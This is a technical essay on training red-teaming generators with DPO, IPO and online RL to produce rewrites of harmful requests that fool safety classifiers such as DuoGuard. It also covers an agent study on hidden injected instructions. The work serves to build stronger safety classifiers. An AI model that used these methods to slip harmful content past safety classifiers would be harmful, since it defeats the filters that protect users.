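Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, because DPO steps directly towards the solution that β defines. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β shrinks each update. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports that with a very small β, gradients stayed weak and the model stayed close to its reference, although the formula for p* implies the opposite. This may be why some researchers describe β the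 other way round. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for instance, associates smaller values with softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference model.

Lowering β seems to loosen the restraint slightly within the range that developers commonly use. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared values from 0.20 down to 0.05 on 22,267 questions. Over this fourfold reduction, the average margin at the first token of the answer rose from 3.79 to 4.07, and the number of confident hallucinations rose from 1,595 to 1,701.

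DuoGuard's value of 0.01 is well below that range, and Deng and colleagues don't report the generator's divergence from the reference model or a run with another β. They train for one pass over the pairs with a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which should offset some of the shrinkage. Still, the generator probably stops far short of the extreme distribution in the table, and the short training and low learning rate may restrain it more than β does.

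### What the equivalence requires

DPO and PPO share a best generator only if the preferences carry the same information as the rewards. With a classifier, developers can ensure this exactly in two ways. They can pick the winner of each pair at random, choosing w with probability q = c_l / (c_l + c_w), or they can count the pair in both orders and weight each order by its probability. The weighted loss for a pair is then −q log σ(βh) − (1 − q) log σ(−βh). This loss is lowest when σ(βh) = q, and the best generator's margin satisfies this equation. The loss in the theoretical part of DuoGuard uses these weights.

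Preferences from other sources may not fit any reward, even if they rank the candidates consistently. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results put A ahead of B and B ahead of C by log 9, or about 2.2 points each. That puts A 4.4 points ahead of C, so A should beat C 99% of the time, not 90%. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch across sets of three responses and show that a larger model cannot remove it. Probabilities computed from classifier scores avoid the problem because each comparison depends on the difference between two fixed rewards.

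A theorem by Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, covers both situations. If a best-fitting reward for the preferences exists, DPO's best generator is also the best generator for the shared objective under that reward. Deng and colleagues base their proof on this theorem and add that, if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the classifier reward, the best-fitting reward is the classifier reward plus a constant for each seed. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also argues that the equivalence is conditional, and constructs a case in which the best policy for the reward objective does not minimise DPO's loss.

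The pairs must also cover the texts that the generator could write. Suppose that the pairs in the example compare only the candidates with c = 0.9 and c = 0.5. At β = 1, DPO's loss is then lowest when the generator writes the second 1.8 times as often as the first, however often it writes the third. A generator that never writes the third candidate and one that writes it 90% of the time can have the same loss. Azar and colleagues give a similar example with three options. DuoGuard samples only eight candidates per seed, so what its generator learns about the other possible texts depends on how the network generalises. PPO also trains on only a sample, but it draws new samples as the generator changes.

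Finally, the network must be able to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. Neither is guaranteed for a language model trained for a limited time. PPO and DPO update the model differently, so runs that stop before the optimum can produce quite different generators even if every other condition holds.

### When the same candidate always wins

DuoGuard's practical algorithm always ranks a candidate that the classifier mislabels above one that it labels correctly, instead of using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This rule breaks the equivalence between DPO and PPO in a way that Azar and colleagues identified.

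If w always beats l, the Bradley–Terry model can match the preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best generator never writes l, whatever the value of β. For a pair that appears in only one order, the loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling as the margin h grows, so no finite margin is best. A loss of 0.01 requires βh to be about 4.6, or a margin of 4.6 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 10. β still affects how quickly the generator moves away from the reference model, but it no longer determines where the generator should stop.

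Small samples can cause this problem even when preferences are uncertain. Azar and colleagues note that an option that wins 80% of the time may win every comparison in a small dataset. If every pair appeared only once, drawing each winner at random would not be enough unless the network averaged over many similar pairs. Weighting both orders of each pair avoids the problem.

The KL penalty still constrains PPO here because PPO uses the classifier reward directly, and −log c is finite whenever c is above 0. Azar and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model trained separately on human preferences usually underfits those that always go one way, which keeps its rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks this unintended protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

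A test of the argument used a toy problem with three options and one recorded comparison for each pair. One option won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, the policy trained with DPO chose that option almost every time, at every penalty strength tested. The test is far simpler than training a language model, but it isolates the effect.

In practice, stopping early can limit the damage. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively and labelled pairs of continuations with a sentiment classifier, always preferring the one with the higher score. They compared runs of several algorithms by plotting reward against divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even against a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly. DPO can therefore still work when the preferences always go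 one way. Like DuoGuard, the experiment used a fixed classifier, but its smallest β was 0.05, and the result also depends on how well Rafailov and colleagues tuned PPO.

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), the algorithm behind ASTPrompter. IPO rewards a candidate with the probability that it beats a randomly sampled rival. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the β penalty always has something finite to work against. The loss for a pair is

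(h − 1/(2β))².

When one candidate always wins, DPO keeps increasing the margin without limit, whereas IPO has a target margin of 1/(2β) and lowers the margin if it exceeds that. If the reference model writes two candidates equally often and one always wins, the best generator under IPO writes the winner 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. Under DPO, it writes the winner 100% of the time at all three values.

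IPO restores the role of β, but it does not recover the classifier reward. If the better candidate always wins in the earlier example, IPO at β = 1 gives the three candidates probabilities of 23%, 32% and 45%. It would give the same probabilities if c were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, because it uses only the results of the comparisons. The formula in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the best generator also depends on which candidates are compared with each other, so a candidate looks better if it is compared mostly with weak ones.

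The fixed margin can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the losing candidate by a log-probability difference of more than 1/(2β), a generator that fits the IPO loss perfectly will still write the loser more often. At DuoGuard's β of 0.01 the opposite problem is more likely, since the target margin would be 50 and the generator could still move very far from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two candidates' probabilities but does not keep either probability close to its value under the reference model.

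## Turning classifier scores into preference pairs

The rule for building preference pairs determines how much information from the classifier's scores reaches the generator. DuoGuard's rule uses only the classifier's predicted labels. Other projects rank candidates by a continuous score, and some also include the size of the score difference in the loss.

### DuoGuard's four levels

For each seed, the generator writes eight candidates in the target language at a temperature of 0.7. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. If two possible next words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at 0.7 changes them to 64% and 36%. Deng and colleagues say they chose this value to get more diverse text. It produces more variety than always picking the most likely word, but less than a temperature of 1. Variety matters because a useful pair needs two candidates from the same seed,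 one that the classifier gets wrong and one that it gets right.

Deng and colleagues discard refusals and candidates of the wrong length, run the classifier on the others and compare its verdicts with the seed's label. They also check whether the harm rating from the generator's base model matches the label. Together, the two checks sort the candidates into four levels:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
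|---|---|---|
| Rating matches the label | Level 1: preferred | Level 2: dispreferred |
| Rating does not match | Level 3: dispreferred, as a substitute | Level 4: not used |

In a normal pair, the preferred candidate is Level 1 and the rejected candidate is Level 2. Both are rated as keeping the seed's label, so their ratings differ only in whether the classifier made a mistake. If a seed has no Level 1 candidate, Deng and colleagues drop it from the generator's training.

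If a seed has a Level 1 candidate but none at Level 2, Deng and colleagues may use a Level 3 candidate as the dispreferred text. The classifier's output differs from the seed's label for both texts in such a pair, so the pair teaches the generator only to keep the label. They call this a weaker signal but use it because it helps the generator follow its instructions.

Deng and colleagues presumably apply the rating filter to the classifier's new training data but not to the preference pairs, because Levels 3 and 4 can exist only among unfiltered candidates. They don't explain which candidates they choose when a seed has several at Level 1 and several at Level 2. They say only that there are fewer pairs than training texts.

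### One seed from start to finish

Suppose the generator writes eight candidates, A to H, for the harmful seed from the earlier example, a request for a way to read a partner's private messages. In the table, c is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, "harmful". The classifier flags a text if c is at least 0.5.

| Candidate | Harm rating | c | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
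| A | 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Level 2 |
| B | 4 | 0.88 | 0.13 | Level 2 |
| C | 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 | Level 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.46 | 0.78 | Level 1 |
| E | 4 | 0.08 | 2.53 | Level 1 |
| F | 1 | 0.03 | 3.51 | Level 3 |
| G | 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 | Level 4 |
| H | – | 0.01 | 4.61 | Discarded as a refusal |

H and F have the two highest rewards, but H is a refusal and F has drifted into a harmless question that the classifier correctly passes. The filters and the rating keep both from becoming preferred candidates. That leaves D and E at Level 1 and A, B and C at Level 2, which allows up to six pairs. D and E also go into the classifier's training data with the label "harmful".

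If the classifier had flagged D and E, the seed would have produced no pair. If it had missed A, B and C as well as D and E, F would have been the only possible dispreferred candidate, and the generator would have learned to prefer E to F even though F has the higher reward.

### What right-or-wrong pairs leave out

DuoGuard's theory allows any two candidates to form a pair and weights the pair by its Bradley–Terry probability, whereas the practical version compares only candidates on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and treats every preference as certain. For the seed above, the two versions differ widely:

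| Comparison | Difference in reward | Preference in theory | Preference in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over A | 2.50 | 92% | 100% |
| E over D | 1.75 | 85% | No pair |
| C over A | 0.55 | 63% | No pair |
| D over C | 0.20 | 55% | 100% |

D and C are almost equally hard for the classifier, but the practical version treats the preference for D over C as being as certain as the preference for E over A. It also ignores the much larger difference between D, which the classifier only just misses, and E, which it confidently passes as safe. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the classifier flagged texts scoring 0.45 or higher, instead of 0.5 or higher, D would move from preferred to dispreferred.

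Label drift and overconfidence can both produce extreme classifier scores. Pairs built only from right-or-wrong verdicts have the advantage of giving these scores no extra weight.

### How many seeds give a pair

Suppose that the classifier is wrong about each candidate with probability p, independently of the others, and that the generator writes k candidates per seed. The classifier is wrong about all of them with probability p^k and right about all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. In either case there is nothing to compare, so the share of seeds that give a pair is

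1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

| Classifier's error rate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |

A more accurate classifier therefore leaves the generator with fewer pairs to learn from. With eight candidates per seed, the share of seeds that yield a pair falls from 94% at an error rate of 30% to 8% at an error rate of 1%. To get back to 94% at the 1% error rate, the generator would have to write about 280 candidates per seed.

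DuoGuard has enough seeds to make up for some of this loss. If it used all 2.06 million, a yield of 8% would still leave about 160,000 seeds with a pair. But the generator would have to write about 100 candidates for every seed that yielded a pair, compared with 8.5 at an error rate of 30%.

Real yields are likely to be lower than the formula gives, because errors cluster on difficult seeds. Suppose the classifier is wrong half the time on candidates from one seed in ten and never wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 5%, but only about 10% of seeds give a pair, instead of 34%. The rating check also lowers the yield. If a quarter of candidates fail it at random, the yield at a uniform error rate of 5% drops from 34% to 26%.

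The error rate that matters here is the one on the generator's own candidates, and training the generator should raise it. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training both an attacker and its target, a chatbot. They trained the two in alternation with DPO, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge whether each reply was safe. The initial attacker succeeded in 54.9% of attempts against the initial chatbot but in only 3.1% against the chatbot after three rounds of training. The attacker trained for the same three rounds succeeded in 74.0% of attempts against that later chatbot.

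Diao and colleagues sampled five prompts per seed, for which the formula gives a yield of about 15% at a success rate of 3.1% and 78% at 74.0%. Updating the attacker can therefore make up for much of the chatbot's improvement. They started each round with 5,000 seeds and collected about 4,800 pairs for the attacker. In each pair, the preferred prompt drew an unsafe reply and the other did not. They sampled five replies to every prompt but don't say how they treated prompts that drew both safe and unsafe replies.

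SEAS also does not need to keep a seed's label. Each seed is a set of three example prompts of one type. The attacker uses it to write a new prompt, and the judge assesses the chatbot's reply. DuoGuard has fewer usable candidates because they must keep the seed's label.

### Pairing the highest score with the lowest

Developers can get a pair from almost every seed by ignoring the verdicts and preferring the candidate with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. For the seed above, they would prefer E to A after the filters removed F, G and H. Without D and E, they would prefer C to A. DuoGuard would drop the seed in that case, but the pair would still train the generator to favour the rewrite that came closer to causing a mistake.

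However, many of these pairs carry little information. If an accurate classifier gives all eight candidates a c between 0.990 and 0.999, the highest and lowest rewards differ by only 0.009, and the Bradley–Terry probability that the highest-scoring candidate is preferred to the lowest is 50.2%. Standard DPO would still treat that preference as certain.

This noise is the part of the score that depends on chance in the classifier's training. It is not random measurement error, because the classifier gives the same text the same score every time. DuoGuard retrains its classifier from scratch in every round, which could reverse the order of two candidates with nearly equal scores.

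Choosing the extremes of a larger group makes noise look more like a real difference. If candidates are equally good and their scores vary only by normally distributed noise, the highest and lowest of eight are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two. Label drift also does the most damage at the extremes. Without the filters, the rule would have made the refusal H the preferred candidate.

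Dropping pairs with a small difference in reward would remove the near-ties but bring back part of the yield problem. If developers required a difference of at least 0.1, a seed would give no pair whenever c was above 0.905 for all of its candidates. A good classifier could easily reach that level on most seeds.

### Pair-building rules in other projects

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, adapted DuoGuard's scheme to train a safety classifier for Chinese. Their generator is another Dolphin model with 8 billion parameters, and it writes four rewrites per seed. Its untrained version then rates each rewrite from 1 to 5 for quality, where DuoGuard rates harmfulness. A score of 3 or more counts as good. Yu and colleagues form three kinds of pair, in this order of priority:

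- a good rewrite that the classifier gets wrong over a good one that it gets right
- a good rewrite that the classifier gets wrong over a poor one that it gets right
- a poor rewrite that the classifier gets wrong over a good one that it gets right.

They exclude pairs of two poor rewrites to avoid noisy training signals. Letting a poor rewrite win gives pairs from more seeds, but DuoGuard never prefers a text that failed its rating. CHILLGuard's rule could reward label drift if a rewrite scored low on quality because its meaning had changed.

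The order of steps in CHILLGuard probably reduces the number of pairs. Yu and colleagues train the classifier on the rewrites and then use it to sort them, whereas DuoGuard sorts its candidates before the classifier trains on them. A classifier usually makes fewer errors on texts it was trained on, and a larger share of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. By the formula above, an error rate of 5% with four rewrites would give a pair for only 19% of seeds.

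Training the generator on these pairs with standard DPO had mixed results. Compared with data from the untrained generator, its data raised the F1 score by 3.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter classifier and 4.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, but lowered it by 4.9 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that adjusts β during training. It raises β when the batch average of βh, where h is the margin between the preferred and dispreferred candidates, is above its running average, and lowers β when the batch average is below it. This version beat standard DPO by about 10 points for the smallest classifier and by about 1 point for the other two. The adjustment depends on how well the generator has already learned the pairs, so it recovers no information from the classifier's scores. It can also at most double or halve β if both averages are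 positive. Because the change is so small and the 10-point gain appeared at only one of three classifier sizes, that gain may partly reflect variation between runs.

Hardy and colleagues built the pairs for ASTPrompter from continuous scores. At each point in a conversation, their attacker writes two continuations and the tested model responds to each. The continuation with the higher reward becomes the preferred one. Both conversations then continue to the next turn, so three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs from one opening text.

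This method produces a pair from every context, but it sets no minimum score difference, and IPO treats a near-tie like a clear win. If the ranking of near-ties is random, their effects cancel out on average, but only if the attacker trains on enough similar pairs. Hardy and colleagues chose IPO over DPO because their reward combines several objectives. But their weighted sum is a single number, so DPO could have used the same rankings.

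In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) used the size of the score difference both to select pairs and to weight them. Their target is an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or payment functions. The generator writes instructions that an attacker could hide in content the agent reads. The score is the share of a known harmful sequence of steps that the agent completes in order, so completing three of four steps gives 0.75.

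The generator wrote ten candidates for each combination of task, harmful goal and attack style. Zhu and Yang kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.1 and multiplied each pair's DPO loss by that difference. They intended the threshold to remove near-ties, but for sequences of ten steps or fewer it removes only exact ties, because one step is worth at least 0.1. A classifier's scores can differ by any amount, so the same threshold would discard far more pairs.

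They also compared several ways of training the generator, including pairs based only on success or failure, which are the closest equivalent to DuoGuard's:

| Training | Attack success rate | Average progress through the harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| DPO, success preferred to failure | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| DPO, more progress preferred to less | Below 37.0% | 42.6% |
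| The same pairs, weighted by the difference | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Ranking by the finer score beat success-or-failure pairs on attack success only when the loss also accounted for the size of the difference. Zhu and Yang suggest that small differences in progress add noise when they count as much as large ones. Small differences were still useful, since raising the minimum difference moderately reduced the success rate. The results are averages over four groups of tasks, two of which had only 14 and 16 test cases, so gaps of a few points are uncertain. Progress through a sequence of actions is also a different kind of score from a classifier's probability.

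### Losses that keep the size of the difference

Multiplying the loss by the difference is one way to pass its size on to the generator. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ inside the loss instead:

L = −log σ(βh − Δ).

When the offset Δ is 0, this is the standard DPO loss. Δ grows with the difference in score between the two texts, so a clear preference requires a larger margin than a slight one. Amini and colleagues got the best trade-off by setting Δ to the logarithm of that difference.

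The logarithm is negative for any difference below 1, so a pair with a small difference can have a low loss even if the generator slightly favours the wrong text. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5 in standard DPO, but a weight of g/(1 + g) with the logarithmic offset, where g is the difference in score. If g is the difference in reward, D over C gets a weight of 0.16 and E over A gets 0.71.

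Amini and colleagues tested the method with classifier scores. In one experiment, they trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to continue prompts less toxically. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the version with an offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came close to the offset version. This sudden improvement suggests that something besides the amount of data affected the DPO runs.

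The toxicity scores were probabilities, so no two could differ by more than 1, and the offset never required a larger margin than standard DPO. The benefit therefore probably came from giving less weight to pairs with nearly equal scores. That explanation fits Zhu and Yang's result and suggests that pairing the highest and lowest scores would work better with some form of weighting.

Amini and colleagues also repeated Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment with 14 values of β. They looked for the runs that no other run beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% of them did.

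Neither weighting nor an offset gives the generator a point at which to stop when one candidate always wins. A squared loss does:

L = (βh − (r(w) − r(l)))².

Here r(w) and r(l) are the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred candidates. The loss is lowest when βh equals the difference in reward, as it does for the best generator under the shared objective. Near-ties do little harm because their target margin is close to 0. IPO is equivalent to this loss with every difference in reward set to 0.5.

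Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proposed this loss, which they called reward distillation, in 2024 for developers who have a reward model and want to transfer its scores to a language model. DuoGuard's classifier already provides such scores.

REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues introduced in the same year, also fits the difference in reward with a squared loss. It measures the margin from the generator at the start of the current round instead of from a fixed reference model. β therefore limits how far the generator moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If the classifier stayed the same, ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same best generator as one round at β = 0.1.

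A loss that counts each pair in both orders, with Bradley–Terry weights, has the same target margins as the squared loss. The table compares the methods on two pairs from the example at β = 1. The second column shows the ratio of the weight on E over A to the weight on D over C at the start of training.

| Loss | Relative weight of E over A | Target margin for D over C | Target margin for E over A |
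|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | None | None |
| DPO with a logarithmic offset | 4.3 | None | None |
| DPO multiplied by the difference | 13 | None | None |
| IPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO with Bradley–Terry weights | 8.6 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| Squared loss on the difference | 13 | 0.20 | 2.50 |

The methods that rely most on the difference also depend most on the quality of the scores. With a squared loss, a few extreme rewards can dominate an update. If the rating had not filtered out F, the pair of F and A would have had a target margin of 3.48, the largest of any pair that could pass the other filters. Developers can reduce this risk by capping the reward. For instance, treating every c below 0.05 as 0.05 limits the reward to 3.0.

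Bradley–Terry weights are less sensitive to extremes because a pair's pull on the margin never exceeds β, however large the reward difference. They also give near-ties almost no weight, without needing a threshold. DuoGuard's theory already uses this loss, so applying it in practice would mainly require combining the classifier's 12 category probabilities into one score and keeping that score when building the pairs.

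## Offline, round-by-round and online sampling

DPO is a loss function that uses preference pairs, which can come from any model and be of any age. Developers can run it on a fixed dataset, on candidates the generator has just written, or on anything in between. In some experiments with general language models, this choice mattered more than the choice between DPO and an online reinforcement learning algorithm.

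### From one fixed dataset to fresh samples at every update

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the range from offline to online sampling using s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the training texts.

- With one fixed dataset, s is infinite. The developers of *OffSeeker* (2026), an AI agent for research tasks, chose this option to avoid the cost of online training. They collected about 21,000 pairs before DPO began, matching the agent's two best attempts at each task with its two worst.
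- With fresh samples each round, s is the number of updates in a round. DuoGuard and SEAS both work this way.
- With fresh samples every few updates, s is small but above 1. Lanchantin and colleagues tested values of 5, 10 and 100 and call this semi-online training.
- With fresh samples at every update, s is 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a typical loop. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and the model takes one DPO step before it writes again.

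DuoGuard's rounds are probably long on this scale. Deng and colleagues list a batch size of 8 and eight accumulation steps, which could mean 8 or 64 pairs per update. If a round produced 160,000 pairs, the generator would go through 2,500 to 20,000 updates before writing anything new. They report results for two rounds, and the untrained generator writes the first round's candidates, so DPO could affect only the second round's.

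### How samples go stale

As training changes the generator, the stored pairs become less representative of its output. Suppose the untrained generator writes plain rewordings of a harmful seed 40% of the time, the classifier catches them, and DPO cuts their share to 1%. More training on the same pairs mainly lowers the probability of texts the generator has almost stopped writing. Meanwhile, the generator may have started producing another kind of rewrite that the classifier also catches. If no stored pair contains that kind of rewrite, the loss does not directly discourage it.

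Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, produced this effect in a small artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. The preference pairs left out some responses. DPO raised the probability of one omitted response from 11% to 23%, although no comparison had favoured it. The reward model trained for PPO also overrated some omitted responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. PPO applies the penalty for straying from the reference model to the responses the policy currently generates, so it can lower the probability of responses that appear in no pair.

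Stored samples also limit what the generator can discover. If the untrained generator writes an attack only once in a hundred million attempts, a DuoGuard round would probably miss it, even with eight candidates for each of the 2.06 million seeds, and no preference pair could then favour it. The generator might still reach the attack in two stages, if training first made similar texts common and a later sample then included the attack itself, but a fixed dataset allows only the first stage.

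The third problem arises only when the classifier is also being trained. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.08 for candidate E and 0.97 for candidate A, so the Bradley–Terry preference for E over A was 92%. If retraining raises the probability for E to 0.95 and leaves A unchanged, the preference falls to 51%, but the generator still trains on the stored pair, in which E is marked as clearly better.

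DuoGuard's pairs are already out of date when the generator trains on them, because a new classifier has by then trained on the old one's mistakes. The generator therefore learns to prefer texts that the new classifier has just learned to label correctly. This can still be useful if the generator picks up a general style of attack that works in other texts, but the pairs no longer show whether it does.

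Developers can partly fix this by rescoring the stored candidates with the new classifier and rebuilding the pairs. Rescoring takes little compute because the small classifier reads a whole candidate in one pass. The much larger generator needs a pass for every token it writes, and sampling takes about 48 hours per round. But rescoring adds no new texts, so developers can't use it to see what the current generator writes or to find attacks missing from the original sample. It may also leave few usable pairs, because the new classifier has trained on the old one's mistakes and will probably get most of them right.

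### Fixed pairs, repeated rounds and PPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on several tasks. In one, they trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions safely, using a dataset of about 30,000 human comparisons. They then tried DPO on the model's own responses, with a trained reward model choosing the better one. They repeated this for four rounds and reset the reference model to the latest version each time.

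| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 71.8% |
| DPO on the model's own responses, round 1 | 86.7% |
| Round 2 | 99.7% |
| Round 4 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.6% |

The first round used the model's own responses, so the rise in safety from 71.8% to 86.7% came from replacing the dataset's pairs, including the human labels. The second round added another 13 points. The task also required helpfulness, which was scored relative to a public model. PPO reached 4.47 on that score, while DPO was at −2.96 after four rounds. A red-teaming generator also has two aims, to fool the classifier and to keep the seed's label, and a high score on the first could hide a poor result on the second.

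Round-by-round DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone on programming problems, where automatic tests gave almost perfect labels. On the introductory problems of the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts after supervised fine-tuning. Round-by-round DPO lowered this to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, the same fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems, compared with 3.2% after round-by-round DPO and 22.4% after PPO. A model trained with DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs solved none.

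The APPS comparison did not isolate the effect of fresh sampling, because Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred text whenever the model failed to write any correct program for a problem. Many of the preferred programs were therefore ones the model was unlikely to write. DuoGuard avoids this by dropping seeds without a successful candidate.

PPO's lead also took careful tuning, and a developer who tried PPO once with ordinary settings could easily have concluded that DPO was better. With a batch size of 64 and none of the following improvements, PPO cut the APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

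### Changing only the source of the samples

PPO and DPO differ in many ways besides sampling. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these differences by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline model learned from a fixed set of pairs. The online model learned from responses it generated itself, with the better one labelled by a preference model trained on the same fixed set. A much larger preference model served as the ground truth.

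Across four datasets, online training generally gave better responses than offline training at the same divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also better. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap narrowed with larger models but did not disappear.

They then tested whether the online model did better only because it had seen better data. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline. This barely helped on most of the datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The benefit of online training therefore seems to depend on the model seeing pairs at about the time it would write them, though some delay is acceptable.

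Pairs from a stronger model didn't close the gap either. When both responses came from a model that had finished online training, the offline model improved only slightly on its starting point. Offline data worked better when at least one of the two responses came from the starting model. This is evidence against training a red-teaming generator on successful attacks collected from a more capable attacker, at least with a loss of this kind.

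The gap between online and offline training could be larger for red-teaming generators. In these experiments, the online model's preferences came from an imperfect copy of the ground truth, and with enough training both methods began to exploit errors in what they had learned. A generator that attacks a classifier can query the real target, so every new candidate adds reliable information about where that classifier fails. Tang and colleagues note that online learning has a clear advantage when the true reward is available. Label drift weakens this argument, because the classifier's score is only part of what developers want, and fresh sampling gives the generator more chances to find rewrites that change the label.

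### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues tested settings between offline and fully online sampling. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, much as DuoGuard does with classifier errors. For user requests, they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They also ran GRPO, the online algorithm that replaces PPO's value network with a group average.

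| Training | Updates between fresh samples | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | No fresh samples | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Not reported |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | 5 | Not tested | 78.7% |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them every update, and GRPO did about as well as DPO with fresh samples. The differences among these four runs are within the margin of error. On user requests, the gain from fresh samples was much larger (25 points or more for DPO), but training with 100 updates between samples was too unstable to use. That task had only 1,000 prompts, so the model would have gone through all of them about three times before any refresh.

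In the mathematics experiments, the DPO runs with fresh samples also updated the reference model, whereas the offline run kept the original, so sampling may not explain the whole gap between them. On user requests, all the runs kept the original reference model.

The offline runs resemble a single DuoGuard round, because the starting model wrote all the responses. If the comparison holds, splitting DuoGuard's long rounds into many short ones could help a good deal while keeping DPO. But samples become outdated as the generator moves away from the model that wrote them, and the number of updates only roughly measures that change. DuoGuard's learning rate is half the one used in these experiments, so its generator may stay close enough to its starting point for the candidates to remain useful. Its classifier also changes between rounds, while the answer checker and reward model in these experiments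 stayed fixed.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each at random, and found no substantial difference. If the same holds for classifier errors, DuoGuard would lose little by using only one of several possible pairs from a seed.

### Newer comparisons

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that the value of online training depends on the size of the model. On school mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of GRPO scored 32.45%, slightly below the best offline methods, while using 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored 58.0%, ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 54.4% and standard DPO at 49.8%. None of the 19 other versions of DPO tested at that size was significantly better than the standard one.

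The proposed explanation is that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. A red-teaming generator would similarly need to cause classifier errors often enough to learn from them, and size alone does not guarantee that.

Online training usually gets more scores than offline training, which could give it an unfair advantage. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) avoids this by giving each method the same number of calls to the scoring function. The task was far from language, as the models had to generate a protein structure that matched a target, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Offline DPO scored between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Online DPO performed about the same with 100 calls, but averaged 0.708 with 1,000.

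The experiment covered one protein, with five runs for each setting, but it suggests that scoring extra candidates helps more when they come from an updated model. A red-teaming developer with a limited number of queries to a commercial classifier faces the same choice about which candidates to score, although there are far more ways to score well with text than with a single target structure.

### How GRPO works

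GRPO keeps PPO's loop and clipping but estimates the advantage without a value network. For each seed, the current generator writes a group of N candidates, and the classifier scores them all. The advantage of candidate i is its reward minus the group's average:

Â_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N) / N.

GRPO gives every token in the candidate this same advantage, so it raises or lowers the probability of the whole text. PPO's value network can, in principle, detect that a rewrite became promising halfway through.

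For the harmful seed in the earlier example, five candidates passed the filters and kept their label. Their average reward is 0.81. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the reward were 1 for a classifier error and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
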